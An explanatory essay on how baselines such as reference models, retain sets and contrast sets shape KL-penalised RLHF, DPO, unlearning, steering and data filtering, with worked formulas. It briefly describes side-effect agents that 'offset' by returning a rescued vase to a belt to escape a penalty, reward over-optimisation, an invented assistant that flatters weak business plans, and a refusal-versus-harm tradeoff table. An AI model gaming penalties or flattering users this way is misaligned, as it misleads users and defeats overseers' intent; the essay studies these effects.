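# How the choice of reference distribution shapes alignment interventions

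## What a reference distribution is and where five methods use one

A reference distribution, or baseline, is the data, prompts or model that an intervention on a language model treats as normal. Developers who want to change a model's behaviour have to specify the change, such as fewer rude answers or less knowledge of pathogens. Most methods also need a baseline to represent the behaviour that should be preserved, or the ordinary case to compare the change against. The baseline may be an older copy of the model, a few thousand questions or a large body of web text. It is mis-specified when it differs from the behaviour or knowledge that its user meant to preserve or compare against.

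These five methods depend on a baseline. KL penalties keep a model close to an earlier model during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Unlearning is meant to remove selected knowledge from a model. Steering vectors alter a model's internal state while it runs. Training-data filters determine what text a model learns from.

### Language models as policies

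A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The term for the resulting distribution over responses comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a *policy* as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, written π(y | x) for response y and prompt x. A model that "tends to refuse" or "writes long answers" has a policy that gives high probability to refusals or to long responses.

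A model acquires its policy in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it on example answers to instructions, producing the SFT model. Later stages often use a *reward*, a number that scores a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model trained on people's choices between responses computes the reward. *Activations* are the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute when predicting the next token from a prompt.

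The training stages produce very different policies. Lambert prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, adds the dates of the two terms and stops. Either policy could serve as the baseline for a penalty on departures. The penalty would preserve the rambling if the baseline were Llama's policy and the short answer if it were Tülu's.

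### KL divergence

Any such penalty needs a measure of departure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same responses, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses y. Each response contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by how often P produces it. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

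Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, an answer and a refusal. An older reference model answers 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. A new policy does each half the time. Then

KL(new ‖ reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

KL(reference ‖ new) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

The KL divergence between the same two models is 0.51 nats in one order and 0.37 in the other. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that researchers often call it one.

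The difference can be much larger. If the reference model refuses only 1% of the time, the two figures become 1.61 and 0.64 nats. If the reference refuses 10% of the time, as before, and a new policy never refuses, the divergence with the new policy first is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. With the reference first, it is infinite, because the new policy gives zero probability to refusals and the reference does not. The order therefore determines whether the penalty for losing an uncommon behaviour is very small or too large for any reward to offset.

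Most KL penalties put the new policy first, a form that Lambert calls the reverse KL to the reference policy. It heavily penalises the new policy for often producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The opposite order penalises the new policy for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the reference model, which is closer to training by imitation.

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the trainer samples responses from the policy being trained and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This estimate covers only the training prompts. A model could stay very close to its reference on those prompts and drift on others, so the prompts are also part of the baseline.

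### A term for the change and a term for the baseline

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training on preferences, state the standard RLHF objective as

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The reward r expresses the wanted change. The KL term refers to the baseline, here a frozen *reference model* π_ref. The weight β, *beta*, sets the price of moving away from it, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer.

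Unlearning has the same shape. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a general loss that covers most methods based on optimisation:

J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

L_f is low when the model has lost the target, usually represented by a *forget set* of examples. L_r is the model's error on a *retain set*, the examples on which it should stay unchanged. Ω is an optional penalty on distance from the original model, and the remaining symbols are weights. An unlearning method can therefore have two baselines, the retain set and the original model. The retain set can be missing, however. Xu and colleagues note that when retained data are unavailable, a method must find a proxy or leave out L_r.

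The other three methods fit the pattern more loosely. The DPO loss takes how far training has raised each response's probability above its probability under the reference model, and compares the chosen response with the rejected one on that measure, so the wanted change and the baseline share a single term. A steering vector is typically a model's average activations on examples of some trait minus its average activations on ordinary or opposite examples. For filters, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) separates a utility function, which gives each piece of text a number, from a selection mechanism, which uses the number to keep or drop the text. In one of its examples, the filter scores text by how likely it is to be a Wikipedia article and keeps whatever scores above 0.9. Wikipedia is then the baseline, and the change is to remove text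 that does not resemble it.

### Anchor, comparison and template

These formulas give a baseline one of three roles, and a bad choice does different damage in each.

An *anchor* is a reference distribution that training penalizes the model for moving away from. Reference models in KL penalties and DPO are anchors, and so are retain sets. Because of the penalty, an anchor's properties tend to persist whether or not anyone wanted them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the usual reference policy as encoding fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adds safe behaviour to the list. It is reasonable to expect these properties from a well-made SFT model, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee them. The same penalty would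 keep a policy just as close to a reference model that flatters its users.

The DPO loss also involves a subtraction, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Its reference model is still an anchor, because the loss follows algebraically from the KL-penalised objective above.

A *comparison* is something to subtract, as in steering. Subtraction cancels what the two groups of examples share and leaves what differs. If the polite examples in a *contrast set* (the positive and negative examples together) are also longer, the resulting direction will contain some length as well as politeness. A poor comparison therefore corrupts the change itself, unlike a poor anchor, which preserves the wrong things.

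A *template* is something to resemble. A filter's template is a *reference corpus*, a body of text that the filter learns to recognise as good or harmless. Albalak and colleagues call this kind of selection "distribution matching" and observe that the target can be well defined, as when a filter detects a particular language, or quite ambiguous, as when it selects "high-quality" data. In the ambiguous case, the reference corpus largely defines the target, so the filter also removes good text that doesn't resemble the corpus.

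| Method | What fills the baseline slot | Role | Usual default | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A frozen reference model, compared on the training prompts | Anchor | The SFT model | The team running the reinforcement learning |
| DPO | A frozen reference model | Anchor | The SFT model | The team training on the preference pairs |
| Unlearning | A retain set, often together with the original model | Anchor | The data left over once the forget set is taken out, or general text as a proxy | The authors of a benchmark, or the developer carrying out the removal |
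| Steering vector | The negative examples in the contrast set | Comparison | Prompts matched to the positive examples but without the trait, or with its opposite | The researcher who writes or generates the examples |
| Training-data filter | A reference corpus | Template | Text with a reputation for quality, such as Wikipedia | The team preparing the training data |

The defaults have exceptions. Lambert reports that the reference model in a KL penalty is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from reinforcement learning. Some training methods use no reference model. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have removed the KL penalty; Lambert's examples include Magistral and Skywork OR-1. These models had longer training runs and rewards less prone to over-optimisation,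 in which the score keeps rising but the quality it should measure does not. Raheja and Pochhi list two methods, SimPO and ORPO, that learn from preference pairs without a reference model.

Removing a baseline can also move the decision about what should change and what should stay to another part of the method. Xu and colleagues describe O³, an unlearning method that works without a retain set. It stores the unlearning update in a separate add-on to the model, and a detector controls when the add-on is active, based on the input. The method is therefore only as selective as the detector is accurate.

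### Reward, starting weights and evaluation sets

Three other ingredients of training are easy to confuse with the reference distribution. The reward is mathematically the closest to it. Raheja and Pochhi write what a KL-penalised policy earns for a response as r − β · ln(π/π_ref). Suppose two responses each have a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2 under the current policy, and beta is 0.1. The reference model also gives the first response a probability of 0.2, but it gives the second only 0.002. The first response then earns 1.00 and the second 0.54. The reward, which was shaped by human judgements, is the same for both, so the whole difference comes from the reference model's probabilities, which were not meant as ratings.

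The model's starting weights are often identical to the reference model's, since the common practice is to copy the SFT model, freeze one copy and train the other. But they serve different purposes, and a reasoning model trained without a KL penalty has starting weights and no reference model. The reference can also change after training starts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines "reference resets", in which the trainer solves the KL-penalised problem repeatedly, each time using the previous round's policy as the new reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) anchors the penalty to the checkpoint that generated the training data, which may be several steps behind the current one, so the method needs no separate reference model. In both designs, the policy can move far from its starting weights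 while staying close to its current reference at every step.

A baseline is part of the intervention, whereas an evaluation set is used to measure the model afterward. A single dataset can serve as both. *TOFU* (2024) introduced a widely used unlearning benchmark of 4,000 questions with answers, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. A researcher first trains a model on the whole collection and then tries to make it forget some authors. In the smallest version, the forget set covers two authors (40 questions) and the retain set covers the other 198 (3,960 questions). An unlearning method with a retain-set loss trains on the retain set to keep the model's answers to those questions steady, so the retain set is its baseline.

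The retain set is then used again for testing. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) lists it as one of the benchmark's four evaluation subsets, along with the forget set, questions about real authors and questions about general world facts. *OBLIVIATE* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, also scores "model utility" on the retain set, with real authors and world facts as additional measures. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes the same score as performance on held-out retain data, which is kept out of training, so the overlap between training and test data may vary between experiments.

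When the evaluation questions overlap with those the method trained on, a high score doesn't show that the model has kept its other knowledge. A method could preserve all 3,960 retained answers, and so get an excellent retain score, while wiping out much of what the model knew about real novelists. Only the questions about real authors would reveal that loss, because they played no part in the baseline.

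## In what sense a baseline carries a value judgement

An intervention treats its baseline as normal, which can mean either typical or acceptable. A reference model's probabilities show only what is typical of that model, because they measure how often it gives each response. A KL penalty discourages the trained model from departing from those probabilities, so it protects frequent responses as if they were also acceptable.

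People also blur the two meanings. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. Some participants estimated the average amount, others gave the ideal amount and the rest gave a normal amount. For hours of television in a day, the mean answers were 4.00 for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 70% of the quantities, compared with the third expected by chance. Books read in a year were one exception, with mean answers of 10.07 for the average, 26.15 for the ideal and 9.90 for the normal amount, so a simple blend of average and ideal does not explain every case.

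In a further experiment, each participant saw pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, with a grade for how well each one worked. The researchers varied the average length and, separately, the ideal length, which earned an A. Participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and the lengths they chose shifted with both the average and the ideal. A control group asked to produce an average stagnar showed no pull toward the ideal, so a distorted memory of the lengths does not explain the result. The same tendency probably affects baselines that people assemble by hand. If a developer asks colleagues to write some normal conversations for a retain set, those conversations may well be a little better than typical ones.

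Language models may have a similar habit, which would affect the baselines they write. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4, now an old model, for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind in 36 categories. In 24 of them, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. A habit of naming small numbers would produce much of this pattern, because the ideal was below the average in 30 categories and two thirds of the first numbers fell between 2.5 and 4 whatever the question, including 3.7 for calories in a day. A second test, which used an invented hobby and supplied the hours and their grades in the prompt, is more convincing. It also found a shift toward the ideal.

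### The vase on the conveyor belt

Research on side effects offers a simpler setting in which to see what a baseline does. The agent here is a program that acts in an environment and learns from reward. A side effect is a change that the reward does not cover, such as a vase broken on the way across a room. One remedy is to penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

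r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the environment, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between them and β sets the weight of the penalty. The formula has the same shape as the KL-penalised objective. The researchers' own choice for d, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach other states, compared with the baseline.

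They tested three baselines, each a reasonable reading of "leave things as they are":

- The *starting-state* baseline is the environment as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise-inaction* baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, and the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square. Taking the sushi off the belt does not shorten the trip. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent takes it off anyway, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state. With the two inaction baselines, the agent leaves the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

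In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. With the inaction baseline, the agent lifts the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation from the baseline and is penalized at every later step. Putting it back ends the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. It did not occur with versions of the penalty that counted only irreversible losses, because they did not penalize lifting the vase off.

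Only the stepwise baseline passed both tests with every deviation measure. A better weight β would probably not have helped the other baselines, because the researchers tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best for each penalty.

The stepwise baseline has its own failures. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, the baseline treats that as the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Closing the door is also offsetting, but here the owner wants it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that the available baselines either allow both wanted and unwanted offsetting or remove both. To separate them, a designer has to know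 which effects are the purpose of the task (a safe vase) and which are only means to it (an open door).

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalise the same action repeatedly or penalise doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related penalty and replaces its fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation.

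### The argument and its premises

The argument that choosing a baseline settles a question of value has three premises:

1. Where the stated target leaves an outcome open, the baseline determines it.
2. Several workable baselines lead to outcomes that people have reason to rank differently.
3. Technical criteria, such as stable training or a benchmark score, do not single out one of those baselines.

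The stated target is the explicit part of an intervention, such as a reward or a forget set. If all three premises hold, choosing a baseline also means choosing between outcomes that matter to people, and technical criteria alone cannot justify the choice. People can make this value judgement without noticing. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), many researchers default to off-the-shelf values that come with datasets and benchmarks, and rarely question whether these put the values into practice. The baseline may still be a good choice, and the premises can hold for one training run and fail for another.

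### Does the baseline do more than stabilise training?

The first premise rests partly on algebra. If a reward model gives every response to a prompt the same score, only the KL term varies, so the reference model maximises the objective. Real rewards are rarely this uninformative, but they always leave something out. Lindner and colleagues divide an ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat the rest of its environment. Designers can usually anticipate what the task involves, but the second part would have to cover everything else that might happen, so it is more likely to contain mistakes. The penalty on change is a rough substitute for this second part.

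The penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps the policy close to that model's tone and readiness to refuse, as well as its grammar. This happens even when practitioners use the reference model only to stabilise training, as they often do, by stopping the policy from drifting into nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly.

In the discussion below the 2020 post, Vika similarly says that, for side effects, the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to filter out changes the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a reference value for judging performance. This accurately describes the designers' purpose, but once the agent is penalized for deviating from the default, the description works as an instruction to restore it. In the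 vase test, the agent returned the vase to the belt because the default was a broken vase.

The premise would fail for a given method if replacing one workable baseline with another, with everything else held fixed, changed behaviour no more than changing the random seed does. It would also fail if later training reliably erased the difference.

### Is the status quo neutral?

It is hard to object to the second premise by claiming that preserving existing behaviour is neutral, because the side-effect experiments contain three versions of the status quo. With one as the baseline, a customer loses a meal; with another, a vase is broken; and with the third, a front door is left open. A language model's developer can also choose among several versions, including the pretrained model, the SFT model and the one now in public use.

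Doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where inaction at any moment would lead to a crash. If the baseline is that crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues use an imagined chemical plant to show that treating all change alike doesn't produce neutral results. A penalty on the mass of waste, measured against an idle plant, favours a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen, though people living nearby would prefer the oxygen.

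A better defence of the status quo draws on an observation reported by Lindner and colleagues, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so preserving those surroundings roughly approximates what people want. By the same reasoning, the behaviour of a model that many users have relied on without complaint might be worth preserving. This defence recommends existing behaviour because it is probably good, which is a value judgement and may be wrong in a particular case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A baseline built from such standards would represent acceptable behaviour directly, though someone would still have to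 write the examples.

The premise fails wherever the outcomes differ only in ways that no affected person has reason to care about.

### Can performance pick the winner?

Developers can train a model with each candidate baseline and keep the one that scores best. Sometimes they can do this without making a value judgement, for example when training collapses with one baseline and runs smoothly with the other.

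In other cases the score already contains the value judgement. Krakovna and colleagues ranked their penalties with a performance function that represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. Taking the sushi scored zero because the designers thought the customer should get to eat it. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares machine-learning benchmarks with IQ research and finds ethical risks in technical decisions about benchmarks.

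A score can hide the value judgement in a baseline. In an invented example, a team tests two models, one trained with baseline A and the other with baseline B, on 1,000 harmless questions and 1,000 dangerous requests.

| Baseline | Harmless questions refused | Dangerous requests answered | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |

B makes fewer errors in total. But A gives eight fewer dangerous answers and 25 more needless refusals, so A is better if one dangerous answer is worse than about 3.1 needless refusals. Ranking the models by total errors assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad, and further testing of the models can't show whether they are.

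Uncertainty about the measurements adds another decision. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observes that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the problem of *inductive risk*.

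Testing a baseline always involves a value judgement, because how many prompts are enough depends on how much harm an undetected error would do. Suppose a model never makes one kind of error on 100 test prompts. Its true error rate could still be almost 3%, because a model with that rate would produce an error-free run about one time in twenty. A team might accept that possibility for stray exclamation marks but not for wrong drug doses. An error-free run of 1,000 prompts would lower the limit to about 0.3%, but would take ten times as much testing.

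Rudner wrote about accepting hypotheses, which is different from choosing a baseline. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends inductive risk beyond hypotheses to definitions of artificial general intelligence. It argues that because a definition can have large social effects, social and political values should influence which one people accept. If anything, the argument extends more easily to baselines, because a baseline directly changes what a developer builds.

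Rudner's critics reply that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. He answers that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some criticism of Rudner but defends a repaired version of his conclusion, arguing that science advisers cannot avoid value judgements in practice. The critics' proposal is partly workable for baselines. A developer who releases a single model makes the value judgement for its customers, but it could instead train one model per baseline, publish the error rates and let customers make that judgement.

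Some philosophers doubt that values have to fill the gap between evidence and conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* cites John Norton, who holds that facts about the subject matter justify inferences, although the entry argues there are good reasons to mistrust his optimism. Even if Norton is right, his view is about what to believe. A team that knew both models' error rates exactly would still have to decide how many refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer.

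The third premise would fail if one baseline did at least as well as its rivals on every measure that an affected person could reasonably propose, by margins large enough to satisfy even the most cautious of those people.

### Is the claim trivial?

If all engineering involves values, saying that baselines do is uninformative. This is a fair worry, since *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that even the rise of deep learning was a value-laden process. Rudner faced the same problem with science. He gave little weight to the argument that science involves values because people choose to do it, or choose one problem over another, since those choices come before the method begins. He looked instead for a value judgement in a step that the method itself requires.

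The argument is that a baseline carries a value judgement because replacing it would change outcomes people care about. Many engineering choices don't have this effect. Changing the random seed, for example, alters some of a model's wording but usually gives nobody a reason to prefer one seed over another. The extent of the value judgement also varies, because a baseline determines more when the stated target leaves more open.

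### Two invented cases

A company trains a model to rewrite the dates on invoices in a single format. The reward is 1 for the correct date and 0 for anything else. The team can use either of two checkpoints, saved an hour apart, as the reference model. They are equally accurate, but one usually adds a blank line after the date. The checker ignores blank lines, so the choice of reference model determines how often the trained model adds one. But the accounting software discards blank lines, so no one has reason to prefer either result. The argument therefore fails at its second premise, and the team can pick a checkpoint at random.

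Another company trains an assistant that comments on business plans. Its SFT model learned from writers who liked to encourage people, so it praises a weak plan 80% of the time and gives a frank assessment 20% of the time. The reward model checks facts and grammar and scores both responses equally. With the SFT model as the anchor, the ideal result of training still praises the weak plan 80% of the time. If the anchor were instead an SFT model trained on blunter writers, with the percentages reversed, the ideal result would give a frank assessment 80% of the time.

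All three premises hold here. The reward leaves the choice between praise and frankness open. A nervous beginner may have reason to want encouragement, while someone about to invest their savings has a stronger reason to want the truth. If both runs are stable and equally accurate, the usual technical criteria give no basis for choosing between them. It is plausible that two such runs would differ in how much they praise users, since *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that training models on particular values changed how much they validated users but not how well they answered questions.

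The anchor constrains the assistant only weakly, though. With a beta of 0.1, an extra reward of 0.14 for the frank assessment would make the two responses equally likely. But the team would first have to notice the flattery, which a test of factual accuracy would not reveal.

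## How the reference model shapes the outcome of a KL penalty

In the business-plan example, an extra reward of 0.14 cancelled a model's four-to-one tendency to praise. That figure comes from an exact formula for the policy that maximises a KL-penalised objective. The formula also shows when the reference model determines the outcome of training and when the reward overrides the reference model.

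### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, and leaving x out of the notation, the KL-penalised objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Training can vary only the policy π. Lambert derives the best π in full, and the derivation comes down to four steps:

1. Merge the two sums and divide by −β. Dividing by a negative number turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

   Σ π(y) · [ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

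2. Write r(y)/β as ln exp(r(y)/β) and combine the logarithms:

   Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

3. This would be a KL divergence if the values in square brackets were probabilities, but they don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution π*. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z.

4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

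π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each response starts from its reference probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows with the reward. For any two responses A and B, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r_A − r_B)/β )

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and training does not change the reference model's ratio. All this describes the end point of perfect training, which actual runs usually don't reach.

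### Raters who lean 60 to 40

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the odds that raters prefer A to B are exp(r_A − r_B). If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With a beta of 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B by 1.5. If the reference model produces A 50% of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and the trained policy produces A 60% of the time. If the reference model produces A 20% of the time, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the trained policy produces A 27% of the time. If it produces A 80% of the time, the odds rise from 4 to 6 and the trained policy produces A 86% of the time.

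The raters and the reward model are the same in all three cases, yet one of the trained policies favours the answer that most raters liked less. Other values of beta change the picture:

| Reference probability of A | Trained policy, beta 10 | Trained policy, beta 1 | Trained policy, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 27% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 86% | 99.6% |

With a large beta the policy copies the reference model, and with a small one it almost always gives the majority's answer. Only one of the nine combinations reproduces the raters' 60%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically use betas between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, a modest preference among raters can override the reference model. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the reward.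 The formula contains only their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

When beta is small, a modest difference in reward can outweigh a strong preference in the reference model. Suppose the reference model favours answer B over answer A by 999 to 1 and beta is 0.1. The two answers become equally likely when A's reward exceeds B's by 0.1 · ln 999, or about 0.69, and any larger gap makes A more likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.69 means that about two raters in three prefer A. If beta were 1, the gap would have to be about 6.9, which means that about 999 raters in 1,000 prefer A.

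If the reference model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise it. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too. Language models generally meet this condition, but training may still never find a rare response. If the reference model gives a good answer once in a billion attempts, a reward gap of about 2.1 at a beta of 0.1 would be enough to make that answer likely under the optimal policy. But a run that starts from the reference model and samples a million responses would probably never produce the answer, so training could not reinforce it.

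### The reference model as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a *prior* distribution by multiplying it by the strength of new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The trained policy approximates the *posterior*, the updated distribution. In the example where the reference probability is 0.2, the prior odds are 1 to 4, the evidence favours A by a factor of 1.5, and the posterior odds are 1.5 to 4. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the factor of 1.5 to its tenth power, which is like counting the same evidence ten times.

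This reading explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the policy that maximizes reward gives only the highest-scoring response, or splits its probability among responses tied for the top score. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and stress that a perfect reward would not prevent it. For example, even if people could agree on the best possible bedtime story, they wouldn't want a model that told only that one.

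They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone makes text repetitive and less fluent. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

The Bayesian view separates defining the target distribution from training a model to approximate it. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot never to swear could define the target as the reference model's distribution with every response that contains a swear word removed. The remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, so the target keeps any flaws in the reference model that are unrelated to swearing. A better training algorithm would only reproduce those flaws more exactly, because they are part of the target's definition.

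The mathematics is well established. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to older work that treats control as inference. But the word "prior" can make a reference model sound more authoritative than it is. A prior is normally what someone believed before seeing the evidence, whereas the SFT model in the business-plan example was frank 20% of the time only because of who wrote its training examples.

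Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as beta. It also does not yet explain why, in other researchers' RLHF experiments, the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Algorithmic bias and preference collapse

In the worked example, the trained policy disagreed with its raters even though the reward model represented them perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this *algorithmic bias* in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They define a *preference-matching* policy as one whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r), so that a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 60–40 split in the model's answers.

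Their main theorem identifies every objective that produces such a policy. They consider objectives that add to the reward a term R, which depends on the probability π that the policy gives to the response. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero and requiring π to be proportional to exp(r) leads to a differential equation, and its solution is

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants may vary between prompts but do not affect which policy is best. That leaves −ln π, whose average is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its responses are. The KL penalty instead contributes −β · ln π + β · ln π_ref. The second term depends on the response, so the penalty matches preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model makes all responses equally likely. No usable language model does this, because most possible token strings are gibberish.

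Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't remove the mismatch. Xiao and colleagues examine the *f-divergences*, a large family of measures that average some function of the ratio π/π_ref. In every case, the optimal policy is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum for the KL divergence with the reference model first, which is the reference probability divided by a quantity that shrinks as the reward grows. Changing the divergence therefore changes only how much a given reward scales the reference probability. For every f-divergence except the usual KL, the mismatch remains even with a beta of 1 and a uniform reference model.

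*Preference collapse* is the extreme case, where the reference model gives one of two responses practically all the probability and the trained policy does the same. If the reference probability of A is 1%, beta is 1, and 60% of raters prefer A, training raises A's probability to only 1.5%. To see how common such imbalances are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small, older models. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even.

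This is weaker evidence of lost minority opinions than it appears. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may explain the imbalance, because the probability of a response shrinks with every added token. A long argument for tea can be far less likely than a short argument for coffee even if the model recommends tea half the time. The model's probability of recommending tea is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that recommend it, and comparing two responses does not measure that sum.

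The word "bias" also implies that a model should reproduce its raters' disagreements. That is reasonable for preferences about drinks and perhaps politics, but a model should not get an arithmetic problem wrong 40% of the time because 40% of its raters did. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the requirement only to prompts with no single correct answer. Even on those prompts, some disagreement comes from rater error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. When disagreement comes from error, favouring the majority can remove mistakes.

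### A remedy that needed the reference model after all

Xiao and colleagues tried the remedy the theorem suggests, replacing the KL penalty with the entropy term and using no reference model, but the resulting models had trouble writing natural sentences. They measured this with *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48. The likely cause is that meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model, which was trained on real answers, does not reliably give the meaningless ones low scores.

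Xiao and colleagues' second version brings back the reference model to test whether text is normal. If the reference model gives a response at least a threshold probability, only the entropy term applies. Below the threshold, the usual comparison with the reference model applies. The reference model therefore determines which responses count as ordinary, though it no longer determines the balance between them. Xiao and colleagues concede that this test of naturalness is somewhat arbitrary.

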